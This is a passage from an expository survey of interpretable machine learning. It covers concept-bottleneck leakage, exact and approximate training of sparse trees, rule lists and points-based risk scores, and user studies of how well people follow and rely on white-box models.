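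Several methods reduce leakage. The most direct is to round every concept value to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this lowered accuracy to about 50% on two-way tasks where the concepts held no information about the answer. Rounding doesn't remove leakage completely, though. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about the data. Training can also penalise extra information in the concept values, which consistently lowered two leakage scores on three image datasets in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026). *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts and checking whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Its new model showed no sign of leakage, while an older type that needs no human labels leaked strongly.

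*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against eliminating leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck throws away information the task needs. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict model identified 48% of the birds. A model that also had 500 unnamed values, known as a residual, identified 73%. It estimated the named concepts about as well as the strict model, and people could still improve its predictions by correcting its concept estimates. An extra loss made this possible by rewarding good predictions when every concept has its true value.

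The residual is clearly useful, but it is hard to see how a model that has one could be fully white-box, since 25 points of its accuracy come from information that nobody has named. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. But it can if it is free of leakage, because its predictions then depend only on the concepts, even if many of those predictions are wrong.

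Correcting some of the concepts can also make predictions worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) used the same extra loss with 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91% of the orders, the average loss at some point rose above its level before any corrections. Adding a penalty on harmful corrections reduced this to 51%, with almost no effect on accuracy. The increases in loss were mostly small, but a user who corrects three of the 50 concepts would reasonably expect the prediction to improve.

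### Do the model and the user mean the same thing?

When a vision-language model supplies the concept values, somebody should check that its "red" matches the user's. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) treat this agreement as a formal requirement in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, and they ran a simple test of it. They took one MNIST digit and made copies, each redder than the last. For the model CLIP, they measured how closely each picture matched the word "red". They showed Moondream2 and Qwen2 the pictures in pairs, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers.

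The three models disagreed with one another in most cases and often got the order wrong. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the same two pictures swapped places. Such answers can't produce a consistent ranking, so a concept called "red" would have no stable meaning in a bottleneck that relied on them.

Barbiero and colleagues then repaired Moondream2, which had made the most errors, without retraining it. They generated example pictures, sorted them by redness, and recorded the internal values that the model's image encoder produced for each. They then matched each test picture to the example with the most similar internal values and ranked the test pictures in the order of their matching examples. The new ranking was perfect, so the encoder had evidently captured redness, and the errors arose when the model turned that information into an answer. The repair requires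 examples in a known order, which a computer can easily generate for redness. For bone spurs, an expert would have to sort the X-rays, which would bring back some of the labelling work that these models were supposed to avoid.

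## What form must the model take, and how is such a model trained?

Even with understandable inputs, a model won't be understandable if training can combine them in any way that lowers the error. The developer of a white-box model therefore restricts its form in advance, and training searches for the most accurate model of that form. This search is easy for some forms, but for others it is among the harder kinds of computation.

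### Accuracy plus a price for complexity

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, write the general problem as

minimize: average loss + C × interpretability penalty, subject to interpretability constraints

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, perhaps with a penalty that helps the model do well on new data. Training for interpretability can add a penalty on complexity, a constraint, or both. The penalty permits a more complicated model if the extra complexity improves accuracy enough, whereas a constraint excludes any model that violates it, however accurate. A lender might penalize every feature the model uses, for example, but rule out any model in which another late payment lowers the predicted risk.

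The number C sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the loss. Rudin explains it for models whose loss is the share of training cases they get wrong and whose penalty is their size. If C is 0.01, the developer will give up one percentage point of training accuracy to remove one leaf or rule. A decision tree with eight leaves and 15% errors then scores 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. A tree with five leaves and 17% errors scores 0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22. Training selects the tree with the lower score, which here is the smaller one.

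The formula can't guarantee that anyone will understand the result, because the penalty is only the developer's guess at what makes a model hard to follow. Rudin, Chen and colleagues expect the first guess to need correcting. In their example, a physician who wants a score for predicting seizures gets a model that uses only one feature and isn't very accurate. The physician thinks the model should include age and keep false alarms below 20%, so both become constraints and training starts again.

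### The usual restrictions

*Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) lists characteristics for developers to consider: additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotonicity, visualizability, projection and segmentation. Sudjianto and Zhang worked on model risk at Wells Fargo and wanted banks to be able to defend their models to regulators.

Sparse models are shorter, and people make fewer mistakes when using them. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. If the mistakes are independent, 73% of those forms will contain one, compared with 3% of forms with the loan model's three entries.

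An additive model is a sum of separate functions, normally one for each feature, so a reader can study the features one at a time. When features interact, the reader has to study them together. For example, if late payments matter more for people with high debts, the effect of a late payment depends on debt. Sudjianto and Zhang note that a developer can still plot an interaction between two features as a surface or a heatmap, but larger interactions are hard to picture in three dimensions. Developers therefore often allow a few interactions between pairs of features and no larger ones.

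Three of the restrictions concern the shape of each feature's effect. In a linear model, every late payment adds the same amount to the log-odds of default. If that is too rigid, the developer can allow a curve but require it to be smooth. A curve in which risk jumps at age 41 and drops back at 42 probably reflects chance defaults by a few borrowers. The developer can also require the curve to be monotonic, for example so that a better credit score never raises the predicted risk of default. Bank examiners expect models to agree with business knowledge in this way, and Guidotti and colleagues report that people trust a model more if it respects monotonicity constraints they have set.

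Projection and segmentation can handle more complicated data. A projection combines several features into one weighted sum and applies a curve to it. People can follow the result only if the sum is short. Segmentation divides the cases into groups and gives each group its own simple model. Each prediction stays easy to follow, but the model as a whole becomes harder to grasp. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore give decision trees four stars out of four for explaining single predictions and two and a half for explaining the whole model, based on their own judgement rather than measurement.

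Small whole-number weights, which are not on their list, come from the scorecards that doctors and parole boards have used for about a century. Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare a card with the points 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6 to one with 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. With the first card, most people can work out in their heads what would offset a new diagnosis worth 4 points.

A short weighted sum can meet most of these restrictions at once, but it misses interactions between features. A small decision tree is sparse and can capture interactions, but it usually isn't additive, and it isn't smooth because its predictions jump at each threshold. The developer has to decide which restrictions matter to the people who will use the model.

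### Sparse decision trees

For a decision tree, the problem becomes

minimize: share of training cases misclassified + C × number of leaves

usually with a limit on depth. The traditional methods are greedy. They pick the question that best separates the cases at the top of the tree, then the best question for each resulting group, and they never go back to change an earlier choice.

Greedy methods can miss questions that help only in combination. Suppose borrowers default when their repayment schedule doesn't match their income, so seasonal workers default on monthly instalments and salaried people default on seasonal ones. Income type and schedule together predict default perfectly, but neither predicts anything alone, so a greedy method may choose neither. On Monk 2, a classic test dataset, Rudin, Chen and colleagues show a greedy tree with 16 leaves that gets 69% of test cases right.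 A tree from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the best possible tree, has nine leaves and gets 73% right.

GOSDT uses branch and bound, which can find the best tree without building every tree. For each group of cases, it tracks an upper bound, which is the lowest score of any tree found so far, and a lower bound, which is a score that no tree for that group can go below. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) gives simple starting values for both. The upper bound starts as the score of leaving the group as a single leaf. Splitting the group creates at least two leaves, and each leaf adds at least C to the score, so any split scores at least 2C. The lower bound therefore starts as the smaller of the single-leaf score and 2C.

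Here is an invented case with 100 past borrowers, 40 of whom defaulted. C is 0.05, and the algorithm is comparing two possible first questions:

| First question | Answer | Borrowers | Defaults | Cost as one leaf | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more late payments? | Yes | 40 | 36 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| | No | 60 | 4 | 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Owns a car? | Yes | 50 | 22 | 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27 | 0.10 |
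| | No | 50 | 18 | 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 | 0.10 |

The question about late payments gives a tree with a total penalty of 0.18. Splitting either group again can't improve it, because the two new leaves would have a penalty of 0.10 even if they made no mistakes. After the question about cars, both groups are too mixed to leave as single leaves, so the best conceivable tree has four leaves and a penalty of 0.20, which is worse than 0.18. The algorithm can therefore discard every tree that starts with the car question without checking any of them. With ten other yes-or-no features and a depth limit of three, 10² × 9⁴ = 656,100 of those trees have all eight leaves.

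Developers usually set C lower than this, which weakens the starting bounds, so the algorithm has to explore further before it can discard anything. It can still save work by reusing subtrees. Borrowers who have late payments and own a car form the same group whichever question comes first, so the algorithm stores the best subtree for that group. It can also pass a budget down the tree. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which searches for all the nearly optimal trees, the budget for one side of a split is the parent's budget minus both the lowest loss on the other side and the penalty for the split.

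The search ends when the bounds meet, which proves that no tree of the permitted depth scores better on the training data. If the tree is still bad, the cause is the restrictions, the features or the data. A greedy search gives no such proof, so the developer can't tell whether a bad result comes from the restrictions or from the search.

### How large a problem can exact search handle?

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Babbar and colleagues estimate that about (2k)^d groups must be examined in the worst case, where k is the number of yes-or-no features and d is the depth. At a depth of five, that is 3.2 million groups with 10 features and 320 billion with 100.

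Bounds and stored results reduce these numbers a great deal, but Babbar and colleagues still describe exact methods as suited only to medium-sized datasets with tens of features and shallow trees. Rudin, Chen and colleagues gave roughly the same range four years earlier. Numerical features make the search larger because the algorithm needs yes-or-no questions. If 1,000 borrowers all have different incomes, there are 999 ways to split them into two groups by income.

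Babbar and colleagues noticed that greedy choices do the most harm near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches the first few levels thoroughly, assuming that the rest will be greedy, and then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On a dataset about bicycle rentals, it took about 10 seconds, while GOSDT took about 1,000. A faster version took about a second. The trees were nearly as good as GOSDT's, but they come without a proof that they are the best.

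*A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) skips ranges of thresholds, because moving one borrower across a split removes at most one error. If an income threshold of $40,000 leads to 30 errors and the best split so far has 22, no threshold that moves eight or fewer borrowers can lead to fewer than 22 errors. For trees that predict a number, such as the dollars lost on a loan, *RS-ORT* (2025) uses a search whose number of dimensions doesn't grow with the number of cases. *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026) uses graphics processors for a related problem, choosing a few features for a weighted sum. It always continues with the part of the search that has the smallest lower bound.

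Sparse models are still slow to train despite these advances. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly optimize for a sparse structure take significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". A lender that trains a model once a year can probably let a computer run overnight, but the delay matters more to a developer who wants to change a constraint and retrain ten times in an afternoon.

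### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction. Rudin gives an example for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
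- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this rule list, though it looks like a rule of thumb. CORELS minimizes the error rate plus a constant C times the number of rules. A rule list is a decision tree that grows on one side only, so branch and bound also works for rule lists.

Because the rules apply in order, the first few set a lower bound on the whole list's score. Once a rule applies to a borrower, later rules can't change the prediction. Suppose the first two rules of a list get 110 of 1,000 borrowers wrong and C is 0.01. However the list continues, its score will be at least 0.11 + 0.02 = 0.13. If the algorithm has already found a list that scores 0.12, it can discard every list that begins with those two rules. Without such shortcuts, an algorithm choosing from 50 possible conditions would have to check more than 250 million ordered lists of five. CORELS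 combines several theorems of this kind with fast data structures, and it found the best list for the arrest data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

The order can also mislead a reader who takes one rule out of the list. The third rule above, for example, applies only to people who didn't match the first two. Falling rule lists make the order more useful by requiring the predicted risk to fall from each rule to the next, so a hospital can identify its most urgent patients with the fewest questions. According to Rudin, Chen and colleagues, this constraint makes the best list harder to find, even though it leaves fewer lists to search.

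### The loan model as a points card

Scoring systems are weighted sums with few features and small whole-number weights. The loan model from the first section converts easily into one, because its weights of 0.8, 1.2 and −0.4 are all multiples of 0.4:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Each late payment | 2 |
| Debt ratio over 40% | 3 |
| Over five years at the address | −1 |

The log-odds of default are 0.4 × (points − 7), which a clerk can look up:

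| Points | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 6% | 12% | 23% | 40% | 50% | 69% | 83% |

The applicant with two late payments, a high debt ratio and a recent move has 4 + 3 = 7 points. The log-odds are 0, so the risk is 50%, as before. Without the high debt, the applicant would have 4 points, log-odds of 0.4 × (4 − 7) = −1.2 and a risk of 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. The card always gives the same risk as the original formula, and the clerk no longer needs a calculator.

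Experts have often made such cards without fitting them to data. A panel chose the points for CHADS₂, a score that doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke. CHADS₂ gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. Others fit a logistic regression and then round the weights. Rounding does no harm in the loan model only because its weights happen to be so tidy.

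### Why rounding can go wrong

Suppose another lender records three warning signs, each either present or absent, and has 100 past borrowers for every combination. Of each 100 borrowers, 7 defaulted if they had no warning signs, 23 if they had one, 55 if they had two, and 83 if they had all three. Logistic regression fits this closely with

log-odds = −2.6 + 1.4 × (number of warning signs)

Now the lender wants whole numbers that add up directly to the log-odds. Rounding gives −3 and 1. A search over all whole numbers gives −2 and 1 instead, although −2.6 is closer to −3:

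| Warning signs | Actual defaults | Fitted formula | Rounded (−3, 1) | Searched (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| 2 | 55% | 55% | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 83% | 83% | 50% | 73% |
| Average loss | | 0.549 | 0.663 | 0.557 |

A model that gave every borrower the overall default rate of 40.5% would have a loss of 0.675, so rounding has removed nearly all the benefit of fitting the formula. Each rounding error is only 0.4, but the errors are all in the same direction. For a borrower with three warning signs, the errors in the three weights and the constant add up to 1.6. The search avoids this because it chooses the numbers together, so a constant that is too high can make up for weights that are too low.

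A conversion factor would also fix this example. With 5 points per warning sign and log-odds of 0.28 × (points − 9), the card would match the fitted formula almost exactly. But one factor can't help much if the weights differ greatly in size. Rudin, Chen and colleagues describe a model with weights of 5.3 and 6.1, followed by many between 0.31 and 0.05. Rounding leaves only the first two features, although the others may matter a good deal in combination. A factor large enough to keep the small weights from rounding to zero would make the first two too large for a simple card.

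The popular lasso method adds to the problem because it penalises the size of the weights instead of the number of features. A penalty strong enough to leave only a few features also shrinks the remaining weights, so rounding starts from weights that are already too small.

Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, give a real example in which rounding failed completely. The model was meant to predict which customers would open a bank account after a marketing call. Rounding turned every weight except the constant into zero, so the model gave every customer the same 11.9% chance. Because this was close to the true average of 11.3%, the useless model looked very well calibrated by one common measure. A search over whole-number weights produced a score with five features that ranked a customer who opened an account above one who didn't 76% of the time.

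### Searching over whole numbers

Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, solves

minimize: average logistic loss + C × number of features with non-zero points

where the points must be whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5. With 20 features there are 11²⁰ possible cards, or about 7 × 10²⁰, before anyone has chosen the constant. The developer can add rules, such as a maximum of three age thresholds, or a requirement that two features appear together or not at all.

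RiskSLIM combines branch and bound with cutting planes, which are simple approximations of the loss. The logistic loss curves upwards like a bowl, so a straight line that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else. For a borrower who defaulted, the loss at log-odds s is ln(1 + e^(−s)). The line that touches this curve at s = 0 is 0.69 − 0.5s. At s = 1 the line gives 0.19, while the true loss is 0.31. Several such lines together follow the curve quite closely from below, and a computer can minimize them much faster than the curve itself. The algorithm then works as follows:

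1. It takes a region of possible cards and finds the best one according to the current approximation, with fractions allowed. Because the approximation lies below the true loss, this gives a lower bound for the region.
2. If the points come out as whole numbers, it calculates the true loss there and improves the approximation with a new plane.
3. If some points are fractions, it splits the region. If late payments get 2.4 points, one part allows at most 2 and the other at least 3.
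4. It discards any region whose lower bound is no better than the best card found so far, and goes on to the next.

An older type of cutting-plane algorithm tries to find the best whole-number card for every new approximation. On artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 cases, it stalled in the 86th round. On the same data, RiskSLIM found a card within 10% of the best score in nine minutes and the best card in just under four hours.

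The running time depends on more than the number of features. With cards limited to five features and a time limit of 20 minutes, RiskSLIM proved its card optimal for 8,124 mushrooms described by 113 features. It couldn't do so for 4,601 emails with only 57 features, where the best possible card might still have had a score up to 28% lower than the one it found (lower is better). In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes on FICO credit data with many correlated features, and it ran out of time on every card with more than one feature.

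FasterRisk saves time by not proving that its model is optimal. It first finds a good sparse model with fractional weights, then makes variants by swapping one feature for another. For each variant, it tries about 20 conversion factors and rounds the weights one at a time, so that later choices can compensate for earlier errors. It finishes within minutes and gives the user a set of cards to choose from. The loan card has the form that FasterRisk uses. Its conversion factor is 2.5, because multiplying by 0.4 is the same as dividing by 2.5. RiskSLIM has no such factor, so simply rounding the loan weights to fit its format would give 1, 1 and 0, and the years at the address would drop out.

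### Additive models, one feature at a time

A scoring system with points per late payment assumes that the fifth matters as much as the first. A generalized additive model drops this assumption and gives each feature its own curve:

log-odds = constant + f₁(late payments) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(years at address)

The curves can be fitted by boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. Ordinary boosting lets each correction use several features, so the model soon becomes impossible to follow. The explainable boosting machine, a popular kind of additive model, allows only one feature per correction when it builds these curves.

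Suppose a lender wants to predict the dollars lost on each loan. The average loss is $300. Half the borrowers had late payments and cost $500 on average, while the other half cost $100. Training might go like this:

1. Predict $300 for everyone.
2. Fit a very small tree to the errors, using late payments only. It suggests adding $200 for borrowers with late payments and subtracting $200 for the rest. Apply only a tenth of this, so the predictions become $320 and $280.
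3. Calculate the new errors and do the same with the debt ratio only, then with years at the address.
4. Go back to late payments, and repeat the cycle until predictions for a separate set of borrowers stop improving.
5. Add up all the small trees for each feature. However many there are, their sum is a single curve that can be drawn on a page.

The small steps keep the model from attributing an effect entirely to the first feature when other features share it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which averaging several shallow trees at each step worked better than other ways of fitting the curves. The developer can then add a few pairs of features, each shown as a heatmap.

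Boosting never has to search billions of feature combinations for the best one, so it can handle sets of medical records too large for an exact search. However, it doesn't naturally produce sparse models. With 200 features, the reader may have 200 curves to study, some of them jagged. Developers can add penalties for rough curves or for the number of curves, but this brings back some of the difficulty of the earlier methods.

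Constraints on the curves can be simple. Suppose the curve for late payments rises in steps of 1.3 for the first late payment, 0.4 for the second and 0.2 for the third. If training allows only steps of zero or more, the curve can never go down, so the model is monotonic in late payments. If the steps must also be few and have whole-number heights, the additive model becomes a scoring system.

Even a neural network can have this form. Sudjianto and Zhang describe GAMI-Net, which contains a separate small network for each feature and each chosen pair of features. Each small network has only one or two inputs, so a graph can show its whole behaviour and nobody needs to read its weights. They recommend this general approach of starting with a flexible type of model and adding restrictions until people can understand it.

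### Must every white box be sparse?

Trees, rule lists and scoring systems all depend on sparsity, but sparsity can't be a requirement for every white-box model. Rudin acknowledges that it makes no sense for pixels. A model that recognized birds from five pixels would be extremely sparse, but no one could explain why it worked.

Even when the data is a table of meaningful features, a smaller model isn't always better. Rudin, Chen and colleagues cite earlier writers who observed that people dislike very simple explanations of things they know are complicated. A loan officer might not accept a model with three features, however accurate it was. For loans, Rudin, Chen and colleagues instead suggest several small models, such as one for the length of the credit history and one for past defaults, with a final model that combines their results. The combined model uses many features, but the officer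 only has to consider a few at a time.

The general problem still applies despite this objection, because it allows any penalty or constraint that suits the field. For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head to the head of one known sparrow and its throat to that of another. It then adds up the weighted similarities and uses the total to decide the species. The model is constrained to be additive in these comparisons rather than in pixels.

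If each field may choose its own restrictions, a developer can call almost any restriction interpretable, and only a test on users can show whether the restriction helps them. In the bird network, a person can see which parts it compared and check the sum, but can't see why the deep network that produces the similarity scores treats two throats as alike.

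## Can a person actually work through the model?

Developers usually call a model simulatable because it looks short enough to follow. Over the past fifteen years, several research groups have tested whether people can actually follow such models. Participants often did worse than one might expect, even with models that most writers count as white boxes.

### Two kinds of size

Most measures of simulatability measure size. Researchers count the features in a weighted sum, the leaves of a decision tree, or the conditions in a set of rules. In symbolic regression, where an algorithm searches for a formula that fits the data, they usually count the parts of the formula. Aldeia and de França (2024), in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, call this notion vague and suited only to methods that produce formulas. A developer can't use any of these counts to tell whether a tree with eight leaves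 is easier to follow than a sum with eight terms.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tried counting the operations a computer performs to make one prediction, a measure that works for any type of model. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether this is a leaf, and choosing a branch. The final leaf takes two more, so a prediction that needs five questions takes 17 operations, and one that needs ten takes 32.

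Whether a person can work through the model depends on the number of steps in one prediction, which Lipton distinguishes from the size of the whole model. A tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 leaves, but a clerk who scores an applicant answers only ten questions. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree treats any group of applicants strangely may have to read all 1,024 leaves. With a weighted sum, each prediction uses the whole model because it includes every feature.

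Path length and the number of leaves both matter, but for different tasks. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave researchers, students and other IT specialists questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. They varied how far down the tree a person had to go to find the answer. When the 69 participants classified a case, going deeper made them significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves slowed them less, and only when the question wasn't trivial. But when participants rated how easy whole trees were to understand, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves. A developer who wants clerks to work quickly should therefore shorten the paths that most applicants take, and one who wants a regulator to understand the whole tree should remove leaves.

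### The same model on a different page

How someone draws a model can matter as much as its size. Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, people preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.9 points. They preferred a coloured diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.3 points. (The survey had used that style of diagram throughout its first part, which probably helped it.)

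*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions test weighted sums of features. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. Participants classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did significantly better on accuracy, speed and confidence with decision tables than with the other formats, and voted them the easiest to use.

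A table and a tree can represent the same function, so this advantage can't come from the function. It may not apply to everyone, though. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) reports that there were 51 participants, none of them experts, and Piltaver and colleagues note that all were business students who had never used any of the formats. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) cite an older study of games in which users preferred trees to tables.

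### Trees, sums and a very small neural network

Not everyone with a calculator can get a short weighted sum right. Slack and colleagues tested this on 1,000 people recruited online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three units in its hidden layer. The models had at most five features, with names like "a" and "b".

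Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no prediction for one case. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two models were worksheets with a blank for every step of the arithmetic. Participants then had to say what the model would predict if one input changed slightly, this time without blanks to fill in.

| | Prediction correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
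| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These results support the usual ranking of the three model types, but the scores are low. If everyone either worked out the answer or guessed, a score of 64% correct implies that only about 27% of people could work through the logistic regression. The same calculation gives 54% for the tree and 20% for the network.

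On the first task, the gap between logistic regression and the neural network was small enough to be due to chance. With a good worksheet, people can carry out a small network's arithmetic nearly as well as a weighted sum's. On the second task, participants' answers about the network were statistically no better than guesses. Being able to do a model's calculation is therefore a weak form of understanding, and a developer who tests only that could call a small neural network a white box.

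For all three types of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on the network. Trees were the only type for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations, but the only models that large were neural networks, so the difficulty could come from the type of model instead of its size. The flow chart may also have given the tree an advantage.

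### Which kinds of complexity cost time?

A developer who penalises complexity during training has to decide which kinds of complexity to penalise. Lage and colleagues ran six experiments on this question, using sets of rules that recommended meals or medicines for aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people and kept 367. Most of those excluded had failed practice questions.

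Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, though the effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the rules used repeatedly, added about six seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no clear effect. A developer who wants to reduce answering time should therefore penalise a new concept five or six times as heavily as a new rule.

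People took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when the rules used named concepts than when they spelled out each combination in full, even though spelling them out made the rules longer. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suspect that defining the concepts in a separate place made the rules harder to scan. The result raises a concern about designs that express everything through named concepts. But these participants had only just learned theirs, and a loan officer who has used the term "debt ratio" for years probably doesn't need to look it up.

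None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did affect accuracy. As in the study by Slack and colleagues, people found it harder to say whether a changed input would alter the result than to work out a recommendation, and in most of the experiments they were significantly less accurate at it.

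### Do people notice when the model is wrong?

A loan officer has to decide whether to accept the software's score, but rarely needs to recompute it. People often argue for white-box models because they make mistakes easier to spot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this claim in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

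Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression with either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some could see the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of the apartments, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

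In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, people would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so their predicted prices were far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the United States as a whole and had the same result.

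In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the harm disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a page full of numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned half the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they got no warning. There was no significant difference among those who were warned.

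The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one task, and a professional valuer might well have noticed the third bathroom unaided. But the harm appeared in three of the four experiments, so it is unlikely to be chance. A lender that shows its officers the loan formula could reduce the risk by asking for their own judgement first, or by flagging unusual applicants automatically.

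Transparency did help the researchers find the mistake. They saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the test apartment accordingly. They had time to study the whole model, whereas the participants were judging one apartment after another.

### Which questions can a computer answer?

People can also use software to answer questions about a model. An applicant may want to know the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and a regulator may want to know how many kinds of applicant the model would turn down. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, propose comparing types of model by how much computation such questions need in the worst case. They call one type more interpretable than another for a given question if answering it for the first type belongs to an easier class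 of problem.

The following tree uses three yes-or-no features:

- Two or more late payments?
  - **Yes:** Debt ratio over 40%?
    - **Yes:** predict default.
    - **No:** Over five years at the address? If yes, predict repayment. If no, predict default.
  - **No:** Debt ratio over 40%?
    - **Yes:** Over five years at the address? If yes, predict repayment. If no, predict default.
    - **No:** predict repayment.

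An applicant with two late payments, a high debt ratio and a recent move gets a prediction of default. To find the fewest answers that would have to change, the computer starts at the leaves and works upwards. A repayment leaf costs 0, and a default leaf is no use, so its cost is infinite. At each question, the computer compares the cost of the branch the applicant takes now with the cost of the other branch plus 1, and keeps the smaller number:

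| Question | Applicant's branch | Other branch + 1 | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address (late payments, low debt) | ∞ | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Debt (late payments) | ∞ | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Address (no late payments, high debt) | ∞ | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Debt (no late payments) | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 |
| Late payments | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |

The applicant needs two changes, such as a lower debt ratio and a longer stay at the address. The computer can find them quickly, even in a tree with thousands of leaves, because it visits each question once.

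Finding the fewest feature changes that flip a prediction is fast for a weighted sum, because changing a feature always has the same effect on the total. The computer changes the most influential feature first, then the next, until the prediction flips. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on all the others, which makes the problem NP-hard, like finding the best decision tree. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are over a billion combinations to consider.

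Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for models with yes-or-no features:

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these features settle the prediction, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
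| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

The table mostly supports the common belief that trees and weighted sums are more interpretable than neural networks. It doesn't support a general ranking of trees against weighted sums, because they swap places in the last two rows. For exact counting, a weighted sum is in the same difficulty class as a neural network.

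Small whole-number weights remove that last problem. A points card with 20 yes-or-no features, each worth between −5 and 5 points, has over a million possible applicants but at most 201 possible totals, so the computer can add one feature at a time and tally how many applicants reach each total. However, the count treats every combination of features as equally likely and includes applicants who are very unlikely to exist. *Hard to Explain* studies the problem of explaining predictions only over inputs that resemble real data.

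"Easy" also means easy relative to the size of the model, which favours trees, because a tree can be much larger than a card that makes the same predictions. The tree above predicts default for anyone with at least two of three warning signs, so a card with one point per sign would make the same predictions. If the rule were at least 11 of 21 signs, the card would have 21 equal entries, but a tree would need 705,432 leaves.

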